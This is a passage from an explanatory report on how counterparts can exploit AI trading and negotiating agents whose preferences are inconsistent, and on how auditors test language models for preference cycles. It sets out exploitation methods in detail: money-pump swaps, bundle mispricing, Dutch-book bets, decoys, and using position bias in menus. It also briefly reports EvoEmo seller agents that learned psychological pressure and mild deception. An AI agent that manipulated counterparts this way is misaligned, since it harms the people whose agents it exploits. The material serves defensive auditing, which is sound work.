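# Exploitation of AI agents with inconsistent preferences in markets and negotiations

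## What it means to exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences

Exploiting an agent's inconsistent preferences means making it a series of offers that it is willing to accept individually but that together leave it poorer with nothing gained. Philosophers and economists have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly as a thought experiment about what a rational person may prefer. It now matters in practice because software has begun to buy, sell and bargain on people's behalf, and a program with inconsistent preferences can pay repeatedly for something it already had.

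The AI agents in this report are programs, now usually built around a large language model, that place orders or answer offers without a person approving each step. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent trades for and that bears its losses. The counterpart is the other agent or person in a trade or negotiation.

Such agents already spend real money. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported in December that OpenAI had opened its Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They were previously available only on a $100 plan. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had even more freedom and never went back to their owners for approval. For a week in December 2025, Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees,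 each with a $100 budget, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

### Preferences and cycles

Here, "preference" means a stable disposition to choose, with no claim about feelings. An agent prefers A to B if it reliably takes A when given the choice between them. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) treated preferences as dispositions that a person, firm or country has over a period of time, and particular choices only as evidence for them. The reason was practical. Choices happen one after another, so if each choice were itself a preference, a chooser could always claim that its ranking had been sensible at every moment, and nobody could establish how it ranked more than two things.

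Most of us expect preferences to be transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent with a preference cycle violates this condition because it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Reasonable decision rules can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a purchasing agent compares suppliers on price, speed and reliability, and prefers whichever of two suppliers is better on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the suppliers rank A, B, C on price; B, C, A on speed; and C, A, B on reliability. Then A beats B (on price and reliability), B beats C (on price and speed), and C beats A (on speed and reliability). Each comparison is defensible, but together they form a cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, mentions this rule among several sources of cycles and works through another, in which small differences go unnoticed. A coffee drinker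 cannot taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, and so prefers one lump to two, and two to three, for the sake of health. But the drinker can easily taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three for the sweetness.

A utility function gives each outcome one number, and the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. No utility function can describe a cycle, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Conversely, a classical theorem guarantees that a utility function exists if the agent's preferences over a finite list of options are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if the agent ranks every pair of options or treats the two as equally good. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function in dollars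 fits the judgments of six language models, though fitting one is a stricter requirement than having no cycles.

### Three swaps and three dollars

Suppose the agent with the cycle holds A and $100, and a counterpart holds B and C. Suppose also that the agent would pay at least $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. The counterpart proposes three swaps, one after another, at $1 each.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | Agent then holds | Money left |
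|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | $100 |
| Swap A for C, pay $1 | It prefers C to A | C | $99 |
| Swap C for B, pay $1 | It prefers B to C | B | $98 |
| Swap B for A, pay $1 | It prefers A to B | A | $97 |

The agent has A again but $3 less. The counterpart has B and C again and $3 more, which it gained without lying or judging what any of the goods is really worth. A money pump is a set of offers like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with the goods it started with and less money. One full round is a lap. Nothing in the agent's preferences prevents a second lap. If they stay the same as the cash runs down, the agent has A and $1 after 33 laps.

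The pump depends less on the assumption about the extra dollar than one might think. Gustafsson argues that anyone who really prefers one thing to another must be willing to give up something for it, though perhaps very little. In his version of the pump, the first two swaps are free and the agent pays only to get A back, so one payment per lap is enough. The pump still works if the agent would pay only a cent, though a counterpart may not find it worth the trouble.

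Two other assumptions matter more. The agent's preferences must stay the same through the whole cycle of trades, and it must judge each offer as if it were the only one it would ever get, which decision theorists call myopic choice. An agent that predicts later offers and how it would respond to them would stop trading partway through this pump, but *Money-Pump Arguments* constructs other pumps that exploit such agents too.

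An agent with a utility function is safe from the three swaps. Suppose the function covers everything the agent holds, including cash, and the agent accepts only offers that raise its utility. If it accepted all three swaps, A with $97 would need to have higher utility than A with $100. That is impossible if the agent prefers more money to less, so it must refuse at least one swap. This result applies to an idealised agent that uses the same utility function for every decision, and whether a given language model behaves like one has to be measured.

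### The professor and the department head

The argument became famous through an example about academic jobs. Davidson and colleagues, who credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, imagined a Mr. S. who could choose among three posts: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. He would rather be a full professor than an associate, and an associate than an assistant, because in each case the prestige outweighs the $500 difference in salary. But he would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige.

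The department head has heard about this. He charges Mr. S. $25 to move from the assistant post to the associate one, then another $25 to move to the full professorship. As Mr. S. is leaving, satisfied, the department head calls him back, having realised that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too. The text breaks off there, but a third $25 payment would return Mr. S. to his original post, $75 poorer.

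The 1955 story mainly illustrates the argument that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three posts, because whichever he picks, he prefers another. The bribes are secondary, and Gustafsson doubts that the story was even meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept. He dates the term "money pump" to a publication from ten years later. On this view, the lost money is a symptom of having preferences that cannot settle a choice.

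Philosophers still disagree about whether cyclic preferences are a defect. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, points out that Mr. S. could stop doing business with the department head and keep both his money and his cyclic preferences. He may also be able to choose when all three posts are available, since his preferences between pairs need not determine his preference among all three. Levy concludes that the money-pump argument does not show that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson holds that the argument succeeds with a more carefully built pump.

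A principal deciding whether to let an agent trade can leave that dispute open, but needs to know whether the agent would in fact pay. Levy's objection is useful here because it separates two repairs. One can remove the cycle, or leave it in place and stop the agent from accepting offers that exploit it.

### Losses with other causes

Agents lose money in many ways that don't involve cyclic preferences, and the cause can be hard to identify from a bank statement alone.

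Agents probably lose money most often through weak bargaining, which is different from having inconsistent preferences exploited. Anthropic ran its market several times with different models, and in one case the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the selling, and for $38 when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. A year earlier, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) similarly warned that users in consumer markets could lose significant amounts when their agents face stronger ones. Knowing what the other side wants is not enough to prevent this. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that accurately worked out what their counterparts valued, but the final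 agreements still followed the opening offers. The seller who got $38 received a poor price, but did exchange the bike for money, and no sequence of offers brought the bike back.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a cruder mistake in a negotiation between two agents running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 5. The buyer valued the item at $41.40. The seller asked for $70, the buyer bid $32, the seller came down to $55, and the buyer accepted. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade, which would have cost the buyer $13.60 by its own valuation. This kind of loss takes only one offer, not a cycle of trades, and a fixed price limit prevents it. The same limit would not stop the three swaps above, because each payment is only a dollar and the agent considers each swap an improvement.

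Deception works by giving the agent false beliefs. If a seller's agent claims that a broken bike is in good order, even a buyer with perfectly consistent preferences will overpay for it. *EvoEmo* (2025) bred seller agents by selecting for payoffs such as the final sale price, and found that they turned to psychological pressure and mild deception. A money pump needs neither, and philosophers deliberately exclude deception. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that you are irrational.

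Persuasion is harder to classify, because pressure can work by finding a point where the buyer's preferences are unstable. The EvoEmo analysis lists buyers' inconsistencies among the things its sellers learned to use. One workable test is to ask what changed the agent's answer. If a new factual claim changed it, the question is whether the claim is true. If the agent answers differently when the counterpart only rewords or reorders the same two options, with the same facts, its preferences are inconsistent.

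An agent may also not know what its principal wants. One participant in Anthropic's market found that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. The agent had little to go on, as the interviews beforehand lasted less than ten minutes. Its preferences may have been consistent, but they did not match his. Ford and colleagues say that their audit measures only consistency, not accuracy. If a person's own preferences fit a single utility function and the model's answers about that person do not, then at least some of the answers must be wrong. But passing a consistency test does not show that the agent has understood what its principal wants.

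An agent whose preferences change because the facts have changed can look as if it is being money-pumped. Suppose an AI travel agent pays $40 to move a flight from Monday to Tuesday because a meeting has moved, then another $40 to move it back when the meeting returns to its original day. The principal has the original ticket and $80 less. This is not a money pump, because the preferences changed with the facts and the agent will not pay again unless the meeting moves again. Davidson and colleagues similarly said they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if they learned that he had changed his mind about the first and last posts after making his first two choices. A record of trades therefore cannot by itself establish that an agent's preferences are cyclic. An auditor has to offer the agent the same choices again, with the facts held fixed, and see whether it would repeat the cycle.

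A cycle in an agent's preferences can have a reason behind it. Levy retells an example from the philosopher John Broome about Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. "Staying at home" is therefore arguably two different options for him, and the cycle disappears once we describe them separately. An agent's options may likewise differ in some way that matters to the principal but that the test left out. With enough redescription, however, no set of choices would ever count as a cycle, so the difference has to be one that the principal would recognise as worth paying for.

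A builder or auditor starts by working out how a counterpart can turn an inconsistency into offers (swaps, bundles of goods at one price, or bets). They then test the agent for preference cycles, estimate how much it could lose through them, and try it against live counterparts. They choose defences after these tests, because repaired valuations, decision rules, shared trading records and market rules each stop different losses. At every step, it helps to ask whether a claim has been proved for an idealised agent, measured in a current model, or only proposed.

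## How a counterpart extracts money through trades, bundles and bets

An agent loses no money to an inconsistency in its preferences until somebody makes an offer that exploits it. For the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, those offers are the three swaps at $1 each. Exploiting other inconsistencies takes a bundle, a pair of bets or a longer menu, and a counterpart can arrange some of these more easily than a series of trades.

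### Trades in sequence

The three swaps work in only one direction. If the counterpart first offers B for A and a dollar, the agent refuses because it prefers A to B. The counterpart has to offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B. It therefore has to know the cycle or find it by chance, and it has to control the order of the offers.

The counterpart also has to charge less than each preference is worth to the agent. Suppose the agent would pay up to $5 to move from A to C and up to $4 to move from C to B, but only $0.50 to get from B back to A. At a flat price of $1, the agent would refuse the last swap. Prices just under the three limits would bring in almost $9.50 for each full cycle. In theory, the counterpart doesn't have to guess a price. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes an ice-cream seller who charges for only the first of three swaps and lets the customer name her own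 price, "so long as she pays something".

The remaining conditions mostly concern the agent, which has to keep its preferences fixed and judge each offer separately. Gustafsson's requirement that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance matters only for the philosophical argument. A real counterpart doesn't have to reveal the series, and an agent that can't foresee the next offer is easier to exploit.

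The blog post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that going round a cycle does no harm if the agent can restore its money at will, so the loss depends on nobody being able to make dollars appear. If an agent's spending account refills automatically from the principal's bank, then as far as the agent's own decisions go, it is back at A with $100 after every lap, while the principal pays $3 each time.

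A counterpart can sometimes find a cycle with only a few questions. With three goods there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles. With twenty goods there are 190 pairs. In practice, each pair may need several questions, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different tries. To map six models' valuations of flights, apartments and hotels, Ford and colleagues planned 300 queries with 15 completions each, or 4,500 calls per model. Putting that many questions to an agent as live offers would be slow and conspicuous. But if the counterpart knows that the agent runs on a publicly available model, it could question the same model privately and pay only for the calls. The answers would be a rough guide, since the principal's instructions to the agent may change them.

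A counterpart can find a preference cycle in an agent's past purchases without asking any questions. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, describes a shopper who buys one basket of goods for $11 when another would have cost $8. Later, at different prices, the shopper buys the second basket for $9 when the first would have cost $7. The shopper has paid $3 extra to have the first basket rather than the second, then $2 extra to have the second rather than the first. A counterpart who collected both extra payments would make $5, a quarter of the $20 spent, provided that the shopper's tastes had not changed between the purchases.

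Longer records contain far more possible cycles, and a record of 25 purchases has over a trillion with ten steps. Computing the average profit over all cycles is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large records. This difficulty does little to protect a principal, because a counterpart wants the most profitable cycle, and Kader notes that an established algorithm finds it.

### The objection that no payment is small enough

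An agent could prefer A to B and still refuse to pay a cent for the swap. The usual answer is to charge it $1 with a very small probability instead. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, another blog post, argues that arbitrarily small probabilities need not exist either, because the lottery has to be run on physical equipment, which can't produce odds below a certain point.

Gustafsson holds that a real preference always has some margin. If money comes only in whole cents, he lets the payment depend on chance, so that the exploiter collects only sometimes but still risks nothing. Neither side can prove the other wrong about every conceivable agent. But even according to the blog post, its unpumpable agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C. For practical purposes, this mostly settles the dispute, because an agent that will not accept even a small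 chance of paying a cent has very little to lose through the price of a swap.

The agent can still lose money through trading fees, because it will go round the cycle any number of times if the counterpart charges nothing for the swaps. If each swap costs the principal $0.40 in marketplace fees, and the agent's valuations leave fees out, a lap of three swaps costs $1.20. A counterpart that owns the marketplace would collect those fees.

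### Offers made all at once

An agent in the middle of a series of trades can notice the pattern and stop. In 2013 Gustafsson proposed a version of the argument that prevents this by replacing the series with a single choice. The department head offers Mr. S. all three posts at the same time, and whichever he picks, he prefers another. Philosophers call this the synchronic money pump.

A year later, Levy raised against this version his objection that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three options. Mr. S. could even pick at random. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, went further and denied that a single choice could reveal a cycle. If choices reveal preferences, then Mr. S. prefers the post he takes, and contradicting that preference requires at least one more choice. A principal need not resolve this dispute, because the synchronic pump involves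 no trades or payments and at worst leaves the agent with a poor option.

Simultaneous offers do cost the agent money if it owns more than one good. Dougherty's customer starts with a pint of each flavour. Similarly, suppose the agent owns one each of A, B and C and receives a form offering three swaps at $1 each: trade an A for a C, a C for a B, and a B for an A. It ticks all three and ends up with one of each good and $3 less. The order of the swaps no longer matters. The counterpart doesn't need to know which way the cycle runs, since it could list all six possible swaps and let the agent tick the ones it likes.

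Reading the whole form before answering may not help the agent. If it leaves the first box blank and ticks the other two, it saves a dollar but ends up with two A's, a B and no C. It prefers a C to an A by more than a dollar, so it would rather tick the first box too. The same reasoning applies to each of the other two boxes.

Dougherty acknowledges that this works only if the agent values each item the same way whatever else it holds, so it fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but not over larger holdings. It also fails if refusing one swap leads the agent to refuse the rest, because the agent is then choosing between all three swaps and none.

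### Bundles

An agent can also lose money when its preferences among single goods contain no cycle. Suppose it owns X and Y, and values each at $60 alone and the pair at $100. These values would be reasonable for two streaming subscriptions with overlapping catalogues. A counterpart now makes three offers.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | Agent then holds | Cash compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
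| Sell X and Y together for $101 | It values the pair at $100 | Nothing | +$101 |
| Buy X for $59 | It values X at $60 | X | +$42 |
| Buy Y for $59 | It values Y at $60 | X and Y | −$17 |

The agent has its two goods back but has lost $17 to the counterpart. The mistake is in the last row. If X is worth $60 and the pair is worth $100, then Y adds only $40 for an agent that already has X, so a consistent agent would pay at most $40 for it. The counterpart would then lose at least $1, because it paid $101 for goods it could sell back for at most $100 in total.

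So the three valuations are harmless on their own. The counterpart exploits the agent's use of its price for Y alone when it already holds X. An auditor who asks only for the three prices will not find this fault, and has to ask what the agent would pay for Y when it already holds X.

The counterpart can also do the reverse with goods that are worth more together. Suppose the agent values a camera body and a lens at $60 each and the set at $140. The counterpart buys them one at a time for $61 each and sells the set back for $139, again gaining $17. A consistent agent that owned the set would not sell either piece for less than $80.

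Some language models have made the cruder error of valuing a whole below one of its parts. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) had models vote on taxes to fund watershed improvements, and inferred from the votes how much they would pay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued improvements to a full region below improvements to a local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that could be scored. No money was lost, because these were only votes, but a trading agent that valued the whole at $80 and the part at $100 would sell the whole for $81 and buy the part back for $99. It would then be $18 poorer and no longer have the rest of the whole.

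Bundles are especially natural in contract negotiations, where the two sides often settle terms one by one. Suppose an agent is renewing a software contract that includes round-the-clock support and a right to cancel at a month's notice. It values each term alone at $60 a month but both together at $100, since a customer with good support is less likely to need to leave. The supplier's agent offers to cut the monthly price by $101 if the buyer gives up both terms. Two rounds later it offers to restore support for $59 a month, and in the next round it offers to restore the right to cancel for another $59. If the buyer's agent values each term as though the other were absent, it accepts all three offers, and its principal ends up with the original terms for $17 more a month, or $204 more a year.

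Neither the supplier's agent nor the buyer's has said anything false. The buyer's agent could avoid the loss by pricing every change against the current draft. It could also compare the final draft with the old contract before signing, if the earlier concessions are not yet binding.

### Bets

A bet is a good that pays out only if something happens, and an agent can misprice a set of bets just as it can misprice a bundle. Suppose an agent pays $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and $0.55 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends $1.15, gets $1 back and loses $0.15. This is a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens.

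The prices imply a 60% chance of rain and a 55% chance of no rain, which add up to 115%. An agent whose prices total less than 100% can also be exploited if it sells at those prices. If it sold the two tickets for $0.45 and $0.40, the counterpart would pay $0.85 for a guaranteed dollar.

Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that a person open to a Dutch book holds "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". This inconsistency concerned Lewis more than swindlers, who are rare and can be refused. The two rain tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, but the agent pays $1.15 for them because it prices each one separately. A trading agent may face the same problem in a contract that never mentions a bet. If one clause pays $100 when a shipment is late and another pays $100 when it is on time, the two together are worth exactly $100, and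 an agent that prices them separately could pay more.

Correct probabilities are not enough to make an agent safe, because it may treat risk differently when it stands to gain and when it stands to lose. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, gave people two decisions on the same sheet of paper:

- gain £2.40 for certain, or take a 25% chance of gaining £10;
- lose £7.50 for certain, or take a 75% chance of losing £10.

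Many people prefer the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of being £2.40 up and a 75% chance of being £7.60 down. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of being £2.50 up and a 75% chance of being £7.50 down, which is £0.10 better either way. When the stakes were small and real, 28% of participants chose the worse combination, and about 60% did when the stakes were hypothetical and a hundred times larger. In the laboratory, nobody chose it when the sheet listed all four combinations, so the error came from judging the two decisions separately.

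A counterpart can collect that £0.10 if both gambles depend on the same event. Suppose there is a 25% chance of rain, and the agent holds a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and owes a debt of £7.50. The counterpart offers to buy the ticket for £2.40, and then to replace the debt with the agent's promise to pay £10 if it stays dry. An agent with the common attitude accepts both offers. It will then gain £2.40 if it rains or lose £7.60 if it stays dry, which is £0.10 worse in each case than the £2.50 gain or £7.50 loss it would have had without the trades.

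The more the agent's attitude changes, the more it loses. An agent that would sell the ticket for £1.50, and would still take the risky promise over a certain debt of £6.50, loses £2 in the same way. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that some pair of offers like this can exploit an agent that judges its choices separately, unless its attitude to a gamble stays the same when every payoff rises or falls by the same amount. Very few of the preferences that economists usually study meet that condition.

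Language models can show the same change in attitude. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower when the wording described losses than when it described gains. The gap shrank in every model when the model could read two cards with more information about the options. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, date from 2025 or earlier. The result is a good reason to try paired bets on a current agent, but we can't infer from it how much money they would extract.

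### Decoys and the order of the menu

A counterpart can sometimes change which of two options an agent chooses by altering the rest of the menu, without changing either option. Suppose an agent is choosing between a $900 laptop and a $1,000 laptop with more memory. It values the extra memory at $70, so it picks the cheaper one. The seller then adds a decoy, a $1,050 laptop with the same memory as the $1,000 model and a worse screen. Nobody should want the decoy, but it makes the $1,000 laptop look like a bargain, and an agent with menu-dependent preferences may switch. The agent would then pay an extra $100 for memory it values at $70, a loss of $30.

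The switch breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if you ever choose one thing over another, you should never choose the second while the first is available. Levy doubts that rational people must always obey it. Maurice has a reason to break it, since staying at home seems cowardly only when mountaineering is an option. A new option can also provide information, such as what a fair price is. The decoy laptop gives the agent no such reason if it already knows what the other two laptops are worth.

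The seller normally gets the $30 only once per sale, because the agent leaves with the better laptop and has no need to come back. A money pump can run again at once only if it returns both sides to exactly where they started. The blog post *Money pumping* calls a pump that does this a strong money pump.

To use a decoy to take money from the agent repeatedly, the seller has to persuade the agent to trade back. Once the decoy is gone, the agent again values the extra memory at $70, so it will accept the cheaper laptop and $75 in exchange for the better one. The seller then brings the decoy back and charges $100 for the upgrade, so the agent loses $25 each cycle. This requires a seller that trades in both directions and a decoy that still works the second time. That is unlikely in a laptop shop, but reversals are routine in markets where the same things change hands all day, such as shares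 or rented computing capacity. Even without reversals, losses add up for an agent that buys often. An agent that overpays by $30 on each of 200 laptops loses $6,000.

Current models have biases that a counterpart could exploit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found models coherent about economic content but still swayed by economically irrelevant features, and *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that they choose worse from longer lists and favour early options. A seller could therefore lengthen the list and put its most profitable item near the top. If an agent reliably prefers whichever of two options is listed first, and would pay $1 to switch to it, a counterpart can extract money without a decoy or a third good. The counterpart lists B first when the agent holds A, then A first when the agent holds B, and collects $2 each time the agent returns to A.

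## Testing whether an agent's choices form cycles

A counterpart needs only one preference cycle to run a money pump, so an auditor should look for cycles before the agent starts trading. In the basic test, the auditor has the agent choose between each pair of goods on a list, then counts the groups of three in which its choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

### Asking about every pair

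The list of goods to test should contain those the agent will trade, worded as they will be in real offers. With 20 goods, there are 190 pairs to ask about and 1,140 groups of three to check for cycles.

Each question should force a choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) labeled two outcomes Option A and Option B and told the model to respond with only the letter. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first or the second. Testing all 190 pairs of 20 goods ten times in each order would take 3,800 questions.

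Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, took further precautions. They worded each question in four ways and labelled the options with random letters in case a model favours the letter A. They threw out answers that named neither option.

For each pair of goods, the auditor records how often the agent chose each one and treats the more frequent choice as its preference. A group of three goods counts as cyclic if the preferences form a cycle in either direction. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) applies the coefficient of consistency, an established summary of the number of cyclic groups, to language models. The coefficient is 1 when no group is cyclic and 0 when the number of cyclic groups is at its maximum. With 20 goods the maximum is 330, so an agent with 33 cyclic groups would score 0.9.

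That score means little without a comparison. An agent that chose at random from every pair would produce 285 cyclic groups on average, a quarter of the total, but few agents are that erratic. A more useful comparison is with an agent that has a single ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. The auditor finds the values for the goods that best fit the agent's answers, uses them to simulate a thousand sets of answers, and counts the cycles in each set. If the agent's real answers contain more cycles than 95% of the simulated sets, random error is an unlikely explanation.

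The auditor has to count cycles in the agent's answers rather than in the fitted scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that the usual scoring method, the Bradley–Terry model, cannot represent a cycle. The model gives each item one number, and numbers can always be put in order.

### Telling noise from a real cycle

An agent with a consistent ranking can still give cyclic answers. Suppose it ranks A above B above C but is unsure, so it chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. If the auditor asks each question once, the three answers have a 22% chance of forming a cycle, which is nearly as high as if the agent answered by coin toss. If the auditor asks each question a hundred times and takes the majority answer to each, the results almost never form a cycle.

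Counting cycles can also miss real inconsistencies. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found in simulations that the classical count has limited power to detect them. The count discards useful information by treating a 51% preference the same as a 99% preference.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. For example, an agent that chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that if choices depend only on where the goods lie on a single scale, A is at least as far from C as from B, so the choice between A and C should be at least as easy.

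Suppose the agent chooses A over C only 60% of the time. It violates the strong condition, but its majority choices still rank A above B above C. If it chose A over C only 30% of the time, its majority choices would form a cycle and also violate weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that it choose A over C at least half the time. Evidence that a model violates the strong condition is therefore not enough to show that a counterpart could lead it around a cycle.

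An agent can violate the strong condition and still have a single ranking, because it may be much less certain about some goods than others. Suppose its valuations of A and B stay close to $10 and $9, while its valuation of C averages $8 but varies widely. It might choose A over B 96% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 60%. The 60% is far too low for the strong condition, even though the average valuations always rank A above B and B above C.

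Noise and cycles need different remedies. An agent whose choices are noisy can answer each question many times in private, take the majority answer, and store it. Without a stored answer, a counterpart can repeat an offer until the agent happens to accept. Suppose an agent accepts one in ten offers to swap A for B at a price of $1, and one in ten offers to swap B for A at the same price. Twenty offers would then earn the counterpart about $2, even though there are only two goods and no cycle.

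If the agent's preferences really do form a cycle, taking the majority of many answers makes it easier to exploit, because this removes the occasional chance refusal that would interrupt the cycle. The builder then has to replace the valuations or restrict the trades the agent may accept.

### Where cycles come from

An agent's choices can form a cycle for the same reason that majority votes in an election can. The purchasing agent that compared three suppliers on price, speed and reliability had a consistent ranking on each criterion, but it chose between any two suppliers by picking the one that was better on most criteria. A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each on two of the three criteria, so its choices formed a cycle.

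A language model can produce this kind of cycle without taking a vote, because it might consider mainly price on one occasion and mainly speed on another. If it picks one of the three criteria at random for each question, it will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Each answer comes from a consistent ranking, but an auditor who takes the majority of a hundred answers to each question will find the cycle almost every time.

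Whether a counterpart can exploit this depends on how often the agent changes criterion. Suppose the agent will pay up to a dollar more for the supplier its current criterion favors. If it picks a new criterion for every offer, it accepts each of the three swaps two-thirds of the time, and a counterpart that repeats refused offers needs about four and a half offers to complete the cycle. If the agent keeps one criterion for a whole conversation, it will refuse at least one of the swaps no matter how often the counterpart repeats the offer. An auditor should therefore ask about all three pairs both within one conversation and in separate ones.

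Chawla and colleagues propose that language models contain many such rankings because they learn from text by millions of people and feedback from many annotators, who value different things. This is plausible, but the study did not trace any ranking to its origin in training.

Factual errors can have a similar effect. When the same researchers asked models which of two cities had more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes answered as if Denver were the third largest of the 50 cities listed and sometimes as if it were the 41st. Groups of three cities that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, against an average of 5.7%. A trading agent could be just as confused about one product's battery life or delivery time. The easiest fix then is to include the correct figure in the offer.

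### Six diagnostics on twelve models

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each option listed only an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the models had to reply with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster used six diagnostics, each with a top score of 1, to measure how well the answers met the requirements of a stable utility function.

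| Diagnostic | What a consistent agent does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with a letter on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Favours neither letter when both stand for the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
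| Continuity | Becomes indifferent at some point as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse one joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score. When it preferred A to B and B to C, it failed to prefer A to C about one time in seven. The other eleven models scored at least 0.957, so they failed at most about one time in 23. An agent answering at random would fail half the time. (The paper's discussion gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its results list 0.857 for Haiku.)

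The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.122. In a single comparison, that score would mean that the useless third portfolio had changed the odds between the other two about fifteenfold. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.920, which would mean a change of about 17%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, which affects choices mainly when two options are close. For agents like these, decoys seem to be a more common danger than cycles.

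The portfolio task may make cycles look rarer than they would be in a shop. Every portfolio had only two attributes, and a majority vote needs at least three criteria to produce a cycle. The researchers also averaged over both presentation orders before calculating the transitivity scores. This removes position bias, which could still affect an agent's choices when a counterpart presents an offer in a single order of its choosing.

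The researchers tested models that answer without thinking first, and took a single token, the unit in which a model produces text, as the choice. Many trading agents will reason before they accept an offer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models satisfied the basic conditions of rational choice, including transitivity, more often when they could think before answering. The single-token results may therefore understate how consistent a reasoning agent would be.

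### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues directly tested and rejected the idea, suggested by the high transitivity scores, that most models have one ranking and occasionally deviate from it. They gave seven openly available models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks were factual, comparing city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In the other two, the models chose which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit.

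The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated the shortfall that a single ranking with random error would produce. In nearly every combination of model and task, the measured shortfall was too large to attribute to random error. This was still true when they analyzed each wording and order separately. Some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

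The size of the effect varied greatly. In the separate tests for each wording and order, the average shortfall typically exceeded the simulated one by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With enough questions, even a tiny departure from a single ranking becomes statistically significant, so a principal should ask how large the departure is as well as whether it is significant.

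A model that allowed up to five rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. But for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the fitted model used only one ranking, even though the answers had failed the test for a single ranking. The simulations assumed equal noise for every item, so unequal noise, as in the example with C's varying value, could partly explain this result. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from errors correlated across items.

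Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the idea of several rankings more strictly. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven principles such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. Each model answered 21 questions at six levels of severity and in both orders, which made twelve sets per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so their measurements had no sampling error.

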